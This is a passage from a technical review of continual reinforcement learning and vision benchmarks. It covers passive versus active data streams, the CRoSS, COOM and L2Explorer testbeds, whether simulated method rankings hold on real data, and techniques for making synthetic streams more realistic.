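The most common design fixes the list of environments, their order and the number of steps in each. Every agent then faces the same changes of environment but collects different data, since a cautious agent and a reckless one see different images from the same level. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, calls change passive if it does not depend on the agent's behaviour and active if it does. Most experiments in the review use passive change. An agent's stream also shifts when the environment stays constant, so Yuan and colleagues include ordinary reinforcement learning as a baseline in *Plasticine*, alongside their changing environments.

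A second design restores control by training every learner on the same recording of one agent's experience. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) provides such recordings from video-game scenarios. However, learning from another agent's experience creates other problems.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. Both agents received identical batches in the same order, but only the active one chose the actions. The passive one generally failed to learn adequately. Suppose the active agent almost always turns right at a certain corner, and the passive agent's network wrongly rates turning left as better. The shared data contain few left turns to correct the mistake. An agent that made the same mistake while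 choosing its own actions would try turning left and discover the error.

Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a well-trained agent, then trained only the copy, using data that the original continued to produce. The copy deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games, although it had started with the same weights and the games had not changed. A falling score on a recorded stream therefore doesn't prove that the schedule caused forgetting. The gap between active and passive learners narrowed when the recorded agent took more random actions.

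*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compares an active agent with one that replays the active agent's batches in order and one that draws at random from the whole recording. The gap between the two agents that learn from recorded data mostly reflects the order of the data, while the gap between the active agent and the one that replays its batches reflects the inability to act.

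Researchers also need to test the agent in environments it does not choose. They can pause learning and score the agent in every environment on the list. This test is still incomplete if the agent can avoid the difficult part of an environment, which is why the NetHack tests started the agent inside the relevant level.

### Appearance, physics and goals

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent's world by several components, any of which can change. Three of them match what a simulator can impose:

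- Appearance is the observation function, which turns the state of the world into an image. Dimming the lights changes it.
- Physics is the transition function, which determines what happens after an action. A slippery floor changes it.
- The goal is the reward function. Paying the agent to hide from enemies after paying it to attack them changes it.

When only the appearance changes, the best action in a given situation usually stays the same. If the physics changes, the agent may need new actions to reach the same goal. If the goal changes, the old behaviour may be wrong. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that extend earlier knowledge from changes that contradict it. Forgetting may be desirable after a contradictory change, so a low score on an abandoned goal is not necessarily a fault.

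Three testbeds for these learners run on different simulators or game engines. *CRoSS* (Denker and Gepperth, 2026) uses robots in Gazebo, a simulator with realistic physics. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built on the engine of the game Doom. *L2Explorer* (Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) is a first-person world made with the game engine Unity and configured through Python.

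| | CRoSS | COOM | L2Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable factors | line colours; colour, shape and symbol of objects; target positions | textures, enemies, obstacles, camera height, goals | light, wall colour, map, objects, rewards, speed and motion |
| Tasks | 150 for line following, 125 for pushing, 10 and 8 for reaching | sequences of 4, 8 or 16 | 5 initial tasks with variants |
| Appearance changes | yes | yes | available |
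| Physics changes | no | partly, mixed with other changes | available |
| Goal changes | yes, in reaching | yes, in half the main sequences | available |

### CRoSS

In the line-following tasks, a two-wheeled robot follows a track of three coloured lines and must switch on one of six lamps. The line colours determine the correct lamp, using a pairing chosen at random in advance. Each task has four tracks, and the next task replaces one of them. The learner was a standard deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and replays recent experience.

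The robot's average reward per step on the first task was 1.41 just after training on it, 1.05 after ten tasks and −0.54 after all 150. Random tasks learned on their own all scored between 1.41 and 1.49, so the drop comes from learning the tasks in sequence. But the reward combines steering with the lamps, so these scores do not show which skill the robot lost.

An easier version of the benchmark helps to answer that. A fixed program steers, and the network chooses only the lamp. Lamps do not move the robot, so the learner's actions should no longer affect which part of the track it sees next. The reward still fell from 1.59 to −0.32, which suggests that the imposed change of colours can cause severe forgetting without help from the agent's behaviour. (One score along the way, −0.75, is lower than wrong lamps alone should allow if the steering stayed equally good, so the separation may be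 imperfect.)

In the pushing tasks, the robot earns 10 points for touching some objects and loses 10 for touching others. Denker and Gepperth write that an object's shape, colour and symbol determine its reward, but under their numbering scheme only the symbol matters. The robot should push objects marked #, X or H and leave the rest. Because this rule never changes, a learner that had found it could have handled all 125 tasks. Instead, the reward on the first task fell from 11.8 to 3.0 after ten tasks and was 4.0 at the end. The network probably tied the rule to particular colours and shapes, so the tasks mainly test how a learner handles changes in appearance.

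The reaching tasks differ in their goal, a point in space that a robot arm has to touch. The agent learned each of the ten tasks perfectly when trained on that task alone. After training on all ten in sequence, it succeeded about 11 per cent of the time with a memory of 5,000 steps and 23 per cent with 10,000. The largest memory gave 39 per cent, but the paper gives its size as 20,000 steps in one place and 50,000 in another. If 50,000 is correct, the agent forgot despite having stored every step, since ten tasks of 5,000 steps make 50,000.

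These reaching results come from a version that calculates the arm's position without simulating physics, which cut the running time from about 33 hours to 42 minutes. Denker and Gepperth found its results indistinguishable from those of the version with simulated physics. CRoSS has realistic physics but does not vary it, and the findings cover only appearance and goals.

### The earlier testbeds

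COOM compared two kinds of task sequence. In one, the agent always shoots enemies while the textures, enemies and camera height change. In the other, the goal also changes, for example from collecting weapons to hiding. COOM trained the agent for 200,000 steps on each task and tested it on every task in the sequence every 1,000 steps. A score of 0 matches the performance of a random agent, and 1 matches that of an agent trained fully on that task.

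Under naive training, the score on earlier tasks dropped as follows:

| Sequence | 4 tasks | 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, new appearance | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New goals | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Changing the appearance caused about as much forgetting as changing the goal. The comparison is imperfect because the sequences that change the appearance also add obstacles that block movement, and those that change the goal also change the scenery and the rules of play.

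PackNet, which freezes the weights that matter most for each finished task, averaged 0.74 over five sequences, compared with 0.40 for naive training. Two regularisation methods forgot almost nothing but learned new tasks more slowly than an agent starting from scratch, much as regularisation slowed learning on the simulated street. On a sequence of harder versions of the tasks, even PackNet scored only 0.20. An unprotected agent showed no loss of plasticity when it went through the tasks ten times.

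The agents in COOM always knew which task they were in and had a separate output layer for each one. This rules out much of the confusion over goals that Meinert and colleagues describe, so the drops in performance mostly reflect lost skills. It also makes the benchmark easier than a setting where agents aren't told the task, and every method did worse with a single shared output layer.

L2Explorer offered finer control. Users set the light intensity, the map, the agent's top speed and each object's colour, movement and reward in a text file, and the program builds that world at the next reset. Its five tasks include finding objects and following a moving one. Its developers planned to freeze the agent periodically and test it in separate blocks. They published one learning curve, for an ordinary method on a simple search task, and no comparison of continual learning methods.

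They proposed measuring the similarity of two tasks by the distance between their settings, such as the difference between two object colours, but warned that this distance may not predict how well skills transfer between the tasks. Their example sequence changes colours and rewards together, so it would not separate the effects of appearance and goals, although the program could vary them separately.

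### What has followed

Task sequences have become longer. CRoSS has 150 tasks, while *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 16 for the longest COOM sequence and 20 for *Continual World*. Other work varies the physics. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) changes the dynamics of two standard simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, over time. When the 2020 review appeared, changes of appearance had been studied less than changes of physics or reward, so a sequence that varies only the light, with the map and rewards fixed, would still be a useful addition.

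Meinert and colleagues want to go further and remove the announced tasks and the resets, so that an agent would operate in one uninterrupted run where its actions have lasting effects. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten of the abilities and conditions they consider desirable, and they propose a small persistent world for testing many of them together.

A world without resets would be more realistic but harder to control. A reset undoes whatever the agent has done, so each episode starts from settings the researcher chose. Without resets, a robot that knocks over a lamp leaves the room dark for the rest of the run, and the lighting then depends partly on the robot. To trace a later failure, the researcher would need a log of the actual state of the building at every step, along with the images the robot received.

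## Testing whether conclusions hold on real data

The phrase "synthetic-to-real gap" usually describes how networks trained on rendered images often do worse on photographs. In research on forgetting, the network may never be used outside the simulator, but a finding about learning methods, such as "replay beats regularisation when the weather changes", still has to hold on real data.

A model can carry over better than a finding does. Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, trained the same navigation network on 1.2 million real images and on 12 million simulated ones. Each version then steered a wheeled robot through offices, a flat and a fallout shelter. The version trained in simulation completed 75 per cent of its runs, against 44 per cent for the version trained on real images. (With only 1.2 million simulated images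 it completed 22 per cent.)

The researchers also compared two ways of training on simulated data. In behaviour cloning, the network copies a program that always takes the shortest path, so its training images come only from good routes. In DAgger, the network drives part of the time while the program supplies the correct actions, so the training images also cover the places the network reaches by mistake. Behaviour cloning succeeded 87 per cent of the time in simulation and 23 per cent on the robot, while DAgger succeeded 91 per cent of the time in simulation and 80 per cent on the robot. The simulated results ranked the methods correctly but greatly understated the difference between them.

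### Where the gap comes from

Appearance is the most obvious source. Rendered surfaces and light differ from real ones, and a network that relies on fine texture will notice.

The street simulator also has a narrower range of objects than a real street. It has only seven tree models, so 200 stored pictures per stage can show each one from many sides. Every real tree is different, so plain replay's lead in the simulator might shrink on real data.

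Simulators also change how often things occur, and how often they occur together. Hess and colleagues gave most options equal probability, though they expect frequency to play a major role in practice. SHIFT also mixes its conditions evenly, while BDD100K, a large collection of real driving videos, is highly imbalanced. A method that handles fog after training on thousands of foggy images may do badly when fog makes up a tiny share of the stream.

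Real sensors and motors add noise. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found errors of about 40 centimetres when their robot estimated its position from its wheels and motion sensors, and 7 centimetres when it used a laser scanner. Because of motor noise, the same sequence of commands could leave the robot in very different places. When a system learns while acting, this noise changes the images it trains on next.

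Simulated and real data can also differ in how conditions change over time. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* points out that synthetic benchmarks usually keep the world constant within each task. Most real recordings have the same weakness. The BDD100K videos last 40 seconds and each shows one set of conditions, so they contain no drift to compare with a simulated dusk.

### SHIFT against BDD100K

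Sun and colleagues tested whether trends in SHIFT match those in BDD100K. For each dataset, they trained three object detectors and three segmentation networks on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in other conditions. Performance fell on both datasets, and they describe the ranking of the networks and the pattern of performance drops as compatible. They show this in graphs, but readers can compare the datasets more closely using their table of calibration errors.

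Calibration error measures whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If a network is 90 per cent confident about 1,000 pixels, about 900 of its labels should be correct. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and computes

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. Suppose a network labels 600 pixels with 95 per cent confidence and gets 80 per cent of them right, and labels 400 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 55 per cent right. Its error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. A network can be inaccurate and still well calibrated, provided that its confidence is low when it is wrong.

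Sun and colleagues compared three ways of estimating confidence. Plain softmax takes the probabilities from a single network. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off random units each time, and averages the results. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. The table gives the calibration error in per cent, so lower is better.

| Condition | SHIFT: softmax | SHIFT: dropout | SHIFT: ensemble | BDD100K: softmax | BDD100K: dropout | BDD100K: ensemble |
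|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Cloudy | 32.6 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Overcast | 14.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| Rain | 64.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| Dawn or dusk | 43.7 | 27.2 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Night | 64.7 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 48.6 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
| Average without clear day | 45.2 | 19.7 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.1 | 17.5 |

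(The six shifted conditions for softmax on SHIFT actually average 44.7, not the printed 45.2, which makes no difference to the argument.)

On average, the ensemble performs best, dropout second and softmax worst on both datasets. Sun and colleagues conclude that the ranking carries over to the real world. But the gap between best and worst is 27.2 points on the simulated dataset, SHIFT, and 0.9 on the real one, BDD100K. Someone who relied on the simulated figures would use several networks to remove a large error, but would remove hardly any on real roads.

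Results for individual conditions differ even more between the two datasets. Softmax is the worst of the three in every SHIFT condition but the best in four of the seven BDD100K conditions (clear day, fog, rain, and dawn or dusk). In rain, its error is 64.3 per cent on SHIFT and 7.7 per cent on BDD100K.

The order of the methods on BDD100K, which matches the order on SHIFT, also depends on a single row, the night scenes. Without that row, the averages over the other five shifted conditions are 12.2 for softmax, 13.1 for the ensemble and 13.5 for dropout, so the worst method becomes the best. Removing the same row from SHIFT leaves its order unchanged. Three methods have only six possible orders, so two unrelated datasets would agree by chance one time in six.

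Several things could explain the difference in the rain results. SHIFT's rain may be heavier than what BDD100K labels as rainy, or the real clear-day footage may be varied enough to prepare a network for wet roads. BDD100K has 10,000 frames with segmentation labels, spread unevenly over the conditions, so some of its figures may also be noisy.

The comparison supports the modest conclusion that night is the hardest condition for calibration on both datasets, whichever method a researcher uses, and that ensembles are worth testing on real data. It does not support using SHIFT to predict how much a method will help, or which method is best in a particular kind of weather. It also cannot test the findings on drift, such as the clear-day accuracy that Tent lost and did not recover when daylight returned, because BDD100K has no sequences that go from day to night and back.

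### Measuring agreement across many models

Three methods are too few to test a simulator. Robotics researchers have gone further, by running many models both in simulation and on real robots and calculating how well the two sets of scores agree. They use three main measures:

- Linear correlation, or Pearson's r, is 1 if the real scores rise in a perfect straight line with the simulated ones.
- Rank correlation compares only the order. Spearman's version is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of models that come in the same order, subtracts the pairs that come in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs.
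- Mean maximum rank violation measures how costly the wrong orders are. For each model, it takes the largest real difference from any other model that the simulator put on the wrong side of it, then averages these values. Swapping two models that perform almost equally costs next to nothing.

These measures do not capture the size of an effect. For the three average calibration errors on SHIFT and BDD100K, ρ is 1 and r is 0.79, although one gap is thirty times as large as the other.

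Kadian and colleagues applied the idea to navigation in 2019. They argued that people should judge a simulator mainly by whether its comparisons hold in reality, and only secondarily by its realism. They scanned a laboratory in 3D, loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation models in both the real and simulated laboratories. With the simulator settings from a public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. When they ranked the models by a score that also rewards short paths, 9 of the 36 pairs of models changed order between the simulator and the real robot.

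Much of the problem came from a rule in the simulated physics that let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it. A real robot stops when it hits a wall, but models trained at scale had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. After the researchers changed a few settings, the correlation for success rose to 0.844 and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. Because they chose the settings to raise the correlation, some of the gain may be specific to that laboratory and those models. Still, a scan of the actual room had not been enough to make the comparisons reliable. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) likewise found that simulation predicted robot results better when its test conditions matched the real ones.

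Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on what changes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five vision-language-action models in three simulators and on real robots. It used one of the simulators, VLA-Arena, to rank the models when the lighting, blur or contrast changed.

| Model | Real rank | VLA-Arena rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
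| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| π0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| π0-FAST | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. When the wording of the instructions changed, all five models ranked in the same order in the same simulator as on real data, so ρ was 1. The next table shows ρ for each kind of change.

| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | New objects | Average |
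|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The vision column is the relevant one for a study of dimming light. SIMPLER has the highest value in that column but the lowest average, so choosing a simulator by its average could mislead. The real rankings are also uncertain, because the researchers made only five real runs for each model, task and kind of change.

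The same study checked whether the changes that hurt most in simulation also hurt most in reality. For each model it calculated

(best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best − worst),

which is 0 for the least harmful change and 1 for the most harmful. On real robots, averaged over the models, new objects scored 1.00, a new layout 0.68, new wording 0.24 and new visual conditions 0.01. REALM gave the same order, while VLA-Arena made layout the most harmful by far. This check suits research on streams well, because a designer who schedules fog, rain and night in turn needs to know whether their relative difficulty is realistic.

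*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared simulated rankings of five model checkpoints with published real-world rankings and found τ = 0.60, which means that eight of the ten pairs were in the right order. With only five models, a random order would do at least as well about 12 per cent of the time. Counting only the test conditions in which a reference policy succeeded left τ at 0.60, and there was too little data to show whether it reduced the serious mistakes.

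### Correlation between what?

Each point in a correlation between simulated and real success can be a model, a task or a mixture, and this changes what the correlation means. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 over all its tasks. Both figures come from one policy on many tasks, so they show that the simulator can separate easy tasks from hard ones, but not that it can separate good policies from bad ones. On one task the policy succeeded in 100 per cent of real runs and 80 per cent of simulated ones, but it succeeded in different ways in the two settings. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared policies and found a linear correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, with more uncertain results for opening and closing things.

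Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, mixed tasks and amounts of training. They rebuilt a real tabletop in simulation from a smartphone video, added 3D copies of the objects, and trained policies for eight tasks on three different numbers of real demonstrations each. This gave 24 checkpoints, which they ran 20 times on the robot and 100 times in simulation. The correlation was 0.76. These are the success rates, in per cent, for four of the tasks:

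| Task | Demonstrations | Robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place block in drawer | 10 / 30 / 50 | 40 / 70 / 100 | 36 / 65 / 95 |
| Hang cup | 10 / 30 / 50 | 10 / 60 / 80 | 0 / 10 / 20 |
| Place cup in bowl | 10 / 30 / 50 | 80 / 100 / 100 | 25 / 55 / 62 |
| Stack bowls | 10 / 30 / 50 | 30 / 50 / 80 | 37 / 78 / 51 |

The real and simulated drawer results agree almost exactly, but the policy that hung a cup 80 per cent of the time on the robot did so only 20 per cent of the time in simulation. That gap is far too large to be explained by chance, even with only 20 real runs. Over all 24 checkpoints, the real and simulated success rates differ by 20 percentage points on average. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to appearance, contact between objects and sensitivity in carrying out movements, and do not treat the simulated rate as an estimate of the real one.

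The simulator ranked checkpoints within a single task much better than the overall correlation suggests. Of the 23 pairs of checkpoints that shared a task and had different scores on the robot, it ordered 22 correctly. The exception was in stacking bowls, where going from 30 to 50 demonstrations raised the robot's score but lowered the simulated one.

This offers limited reassurance, because the checkpoints within a task differed only in how many demonstrations they had trained on. More demonstrations almost always help, so the order was easy to predict. The test did not check whether the simulator correctly ranks two learning methods given the same data, which is the comparison most studies of forgetting make.

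Any such test needs to average over many runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explains that a real run and a simulated run can have different outcomes even from the same starting position. To address this, the study averaged 20 simulated runs that started from points within a two-centimetre square around the real starting position.

### The missing test for continual learning

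No published study appears to have run the same continual learning methods on both a simulated stream and a matching real one. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) listed the transfer of benchmark results to real life as future work, and that question still seems open.

Some studies come close to testing whether conclusions from synthetic streams hold on real ones. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested their theory on both real-world and synthetic benchmarks, but the synthetic ones were altered versions of CIFAR-10 and do not correspond to the real ones. One of the benchmarks they call real-world, Meta-World, is itself a robot simulator. *SimCS* (2022) mixed simulated driving images into training on a real stream. Up to about five simulated batches for each real one improved results in all four conditions, while eight or more lowered them in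 three. This result is useful for training a model, but it does not show whether a ranking of methods made in CARLA would hold on the real stream.

F4R provides a little evidence about forgetting itself. Yu and colleagues trained its policies further in simulated copies of situations where the robot had failed, mixing in some of the original real demonstrations. When they left out the real demonstrations, success on the robot fell by 8.75 points in the original situations and by 3.75 in the difficult ones. They conclude that the real data mainly prevented forgetting. This agrees with the success of replay on the simulated street, but they did not measure the same drop in simulation, so the result doesn't test the simulator.

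The weather results also partly match, in that regularisation had drawbacks both on the simulated street and on the real driving images in *MILE*, though the networks, tasks and measures all differed.

A proper test would take a lot of work but would not be complicated. A team could film one route at several light levels, then render a similar route with the same order of conditions and number of images per stage. It would train perhaps ten methods on both streams, along with naive and joint training, using several random seeds and the same number of weight updates on each stream. The team would then correlate the methods' scores on the two streams, scoring each method by its gain over naive training because raw accuracy mostly reflects how hard the images are.

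The team should also film a second real route in another city. If the method rankings from the two cities correlate at ρ = 0.7, it would be unreasonable to require 0.95 from a simulator. A simulated stream that predicts the first city's ranking as well as the second city does would be good enough for choosing methods.

### Should simulation come first?

Hess and colleagues argue that researchers should ideally overcome forgetting in a well-understood simulation first and match real-world statistics later. If forgetting is unavoidable even when every factor is known, they see "limited hope" for real settings. Dziadzio and colleagues similarly believe that any lifelong learner must be able to handle their drawn shapes before it tackles more complicated real data.

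*Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) recommends testing methods in simulation or on toy problems before using them on autonomous agents. This is sound practical advice, because a method that fails in these tests does less damage than one that fails on an agent. But rejecting a method because it failed in simulation also assumes that the simulated problem is no harder than the real one.

That assumption sometimes fails. Softmax confidence was far worse in SHIFT's simulated rain than in real rain. In F4R, 19 of the 24 checkpoints scored lower in simulation than on the robot, probably because they were trained on real demonstrations and the rendered scenes looked different.

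The clearest case is Learning to Prompt, whose pretrained network suits photographs but performed poorly on the drawn shapes, starting with the first task. A developer who required methods to succeed in simulation first would have to reject it, even though it may work well on the photographs it is meant for.

Dziadzio and colleagues reasonably reply that satellite images, astronomical images and medical scans are also far from ordinary photographs, so the failure on drawn shapes may be a useful warning for those uses. It is a poor guide for sorting everyday photographs.

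The argument of Hess and colleagues concerns only forgetting, so it can still hold in this case if researchers distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn. A method forgets if its accuracy is high just after each stage, and also under joint training from the same pretrained network, but low at the end of the stream. If either of the first two accuracies is low, unfamiliar images may be the cause, and the result gives little evidence about forgetting on real data.

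Even clear forgetting may be specific to unfamiliar images, since Dziadzio and colleagues expect models to forget more when they adapt to data far from their pretraining data. Repeating the test with a more realistic generator, such as *PUG*, would help rule this out. Networks trained from scratch, like those in the 2021 street experiments, have no pretraining on photographs that could distort the results. The argument that conclusions carry over to real data is therefore stronger for them than for the pretrained models that most developers now start from.

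## Making streams more realistic while keeping control

More realistic images would make it easier to tell whether a pretrained model is forgetting or struggling with unfamiliar images, but most ways of producing realistic images reduce the researcher's control.

### More and better assets

Adding assets does not reduce control, because the program still picks each object from a list with adjustable probabilities. In the simulated street, each of the seven tree models appears more than sixty times per stage. With 70 models, each would appear about six times, and the light, weather and layout settings would stay the same.

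Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale for robot arms in *InternData-A1*, using 3,185 rigid objects, 321 objects with moving parts, 20 scanned garments and 227 rooms. A recorded episode cost less than a third of a US cent to generate. They pretrained the same robot model on this dataset and on RoboCasa, an earlier simulated dataset. On simulated tasks without clutter, the model succeeded 60 per cent of the time after pretraining on InternData-A1 and 50 per cent after RoboCasa. When a real robot sorted rubbish, the success rates were 90 and 23 per cent. InternData-A1 also has eight times as many episodes as RoboCasa and more realistic rendering, so its assets may explain only part of the gain.

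Araya-Martinez et al. (2026) isolated the effect of asset quality in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*. They trained detectors on 4,000 rendered images of 32 industrial parts and tested them on 508 photographs. Their main score, from 0 to 100, penalises missed and false detections and counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. Detectors scored 92.5 when trained on parts modelled and surfaced by hand, and 86.8 when trained on parts that a generative model had built from photographs.

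The main drawback of adding assets is the preparation, since somebody has to give each object its physical properties and make its surface respond to the simulator's switches. New assets can also add an unplanned change. If a stream introduces trees from one library and then lamps from another, the visual style changes along with the class.

### Fitting the settings to a real place

Calibration means choosing the simulator's settings so that its output matches real-world measurements. For example, a researcher who knows that it rains 8 per cent of the time in a city can replace the street simulator's default of 20 per cent with that figure and still adjust every factor.

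Matching how factors occur together in real data can make results harder to interpret. A simulator that thins the crowds whenever rain starts is more realistic, but a drop in accuracy could then come from the rain or from the smaller crowds. A switch that turns such links off helps, because the researcher can then run the stream with and without them.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *muSync-GS*, calibrated a model of how a car's body tips forward under braking, which matters for video because the camera tips with it. They fitted the model to two recorded drives in an Audi and tested it on a third, repeating this so that each of the three drives served once as the test. Over the first half second of 14 braking events, the predicted angle was off by 0.062 degrees on average, and its correlation with the measured angle was 0.90. Another vehicle would need its own fitted values. Similarly,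 the settings that Kadian and colleagues tuned for one laboratory may not suit another building.

### Randomising many factors

Domain randomisation varies many settings widely, in the hope that real images will look like one more variation. It can work better than careful realism. When Araya-Martinez and colleagues replaced the hand-made surfaces of their parts with random materials, the detection score on photographs rose from 92.5 to 95.1. Letting objects fall into place under simulated gravity helped more than any other single choice. The researchers treat these gains as specific to the combinations they tested, not as independent effects.

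In a study of forgetting, however, randomisation can blur the change the researcher scheduled. Suppose the scheduled light level drops from 76.8 to 19.2 lux, which is two halvings, while the program also varies each image's light between an eighth and eight times that level. If it spreads the values evenly over those six doublings, two thirds of the images in each stage fall in a range that both stages share. The network therefore trains on much of the dark stage's range during the bright stage and has less to forget.

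The remedy is to change the scheduled factor only as planned and randomise the others over the same ranges in every stage. The random factors then add noise, which more images can average out, but they do not bias the results toward any one stage.

"Randomised" data can also contain an order. By default, Araya-Martinez and colleagues' program raises the total light from the first frame to the last, using

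E(f) = E_max · u^γ, with u = f / (N − 1),

where E_max is a fixed upper limit, f is the frame number, N is the number of frames and γ sets how long the light stays low. With γ = 2, the halfway frame gets a quarter of the maximum. This does no harm in ordinary training, which shuffles the images, but anyone who read the files in order would have a brightening stream without having planned one.

### Rebuilding real scenes

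A researcher can also reconstruct a real street from photographs and add the simulated changes to it. Gaussian splatting, a common technique, represents a scene as many soft blobs and adjusts their position, shape, opacity and colour until they reproduce the photographs. *muSync-GS* applies it to recordings from Waymo, the self-driving car company, and adds rain or snow at a chosen rate.

The rain setting determines the depth of water on the road, h, which affects both the road's appearance and the tyres' grip:

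grip = dry grip × [r + (1 − r) · e^(−h/h₀)],

where r is the share of grip left on a flooded road and h₀ sets how quickly grip falls. The simulated car therefore takes longer to stop in heavier rain, and the camera travels further. Chen and colleagues recovered the car's forward progress from the finished videos and compared it with a standard vehicle simulator. The error was 0.004 on a normalised scale, against 0.086 to 0.127 for three video-editing models, which added rain to the picture but left the braking much as it was. A study of appearance alone would need the opposite, and a version of the program with dry-road braking provides it.

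Reconstruction works scene by scene, and the car in *muSync-GS* follows the recorded route. The reconstructed surfaces also keep the light from the original photographs, so a street scanned at noon keeps its noon shadows when the simulated sun goes down. This lowered scores in tests by Araya-Martinez and colleagues, where parts with scanned shapes and surfaces scored 86.6 and the same shapes with random surfaces scored 92.8. Scanning the background of the test site did not help either (92.1, against 92.5 with random backgrounds).

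### Repainting simulator output

A video model can repaint a plain simulation so that it looks like camera footage. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *DemoFoundry*, published such a system for robot arms in November 2026. It works in four steps:

1. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, builds a simple 3D copy of a photographed scene and writes a program that performs the task.
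2. The simulator runs the program with the objects in random positions, keeps the successful runs, and records the video, the robot's states and its actions.
3. An image model combines the first simulated frame with the photograph to make a realistic starting picture.
4. A video model repaints the rest, taking the motion from the simulation and the appearance from the starting picture.

To train the video model, the team replayed real robot recordings in simulation and kept 1,884 pairs of real and simulated videos. They kept a pair only if the outlines of every visible object overlapped by at least 80 per cent in the frames they checked. In their test of this procedure, only about 40 per cent of recordings passed after three rounds of corrections.

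They then trained two kinds of robot policy on 50 demonstrations per task and ran each one 90 times on a real robot, across three tasks. The figures are average success rates in per cent.

| Training data | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw simulation | 12.2 | 27.8 |
| Repainted simulation | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| Real demonstrations | 48.9 | 62.2 |
| Real, plus 100 raw simulated | 47.8 | 63.3 |
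| Real, plus 100 repainted | 72.2 | 82.2 |

The raw and repainted sets contain the same movements, so the gain in the second row comes from the change in appearance. The remaining gap to real data is two successes out of 90 for each policy, which is too small to tell whether they differ.

Repainting costs about 77 US cents for a 30-second demonstration filmed by three cameras, plus about 9 dollars per task for the programming. At the same rate, repainting the 75-minute stream of the dimming street would take about 13 hours on one data-centre graphics card and cost 38 dollars.

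Repainted video is useful only if it still matches the recorded actions, so Wang and colleagues compared it with the simulator's video at the same moments. They checked whether the gripper and objects were in the right places, whether the pixels moved the same way, whether longer paths agreed, and whether events such as a grasp involved the same object within half a second. About 97 per cent of positions and 95 per cent of events matched. The same model matched 81 per cent of events before it was trained on the paired videos.

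All four checks concern position, movement and timing, which are what action labels describe, but none measures light. The video model's instructions are to take colours, materials and lighting from the starting picture and ignore those in the simulation. If a researcher dimmed the simulated lamp on a schedule, the repainted room would probably stay as bright as before. A darker starting picture would help, but then the light level would depend on the image model that made the picture.

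Errors can also build up over long streams, because the system repaints about six and a half seconds at a time and starts each piece from the last frame of the one before. Wang and colleagues list this drift as an unsolved problem. A 30-second demonstration needs five pieces per camera, while the 75-minute street would need nearly 700.

### Checking a factor after repainting

Because of these problems, a stream designer needs to test the scheduled factor directly by rendering a scene at a known setting, repainting it, recovering the factor from the result and comparing the recovered value with the original setting. *muSync-GS* comes close to this for the car's motion.

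Here is an invented example with fog. In even fog, the contrast of an object fades with distance d roughly as e^(−βd), where β is the fog density. Place two identical black-and-white boards in the scene, 20 and 70 metres from the camera. The density is then

β = ln(contrast of near board / contrast of far board) / 50.

Suppose that the setting is 0.04 per metre, and the boards in the repainted picture have contrasts of 0.60 and 0.21. The recovered density is ln(0.60/0.21) / 50 = 0.021, about half of what the researcher asked for. Repeating this at four settings might give:

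| Fog setting | Recovered from raw render | Recovered after repainting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.021 |

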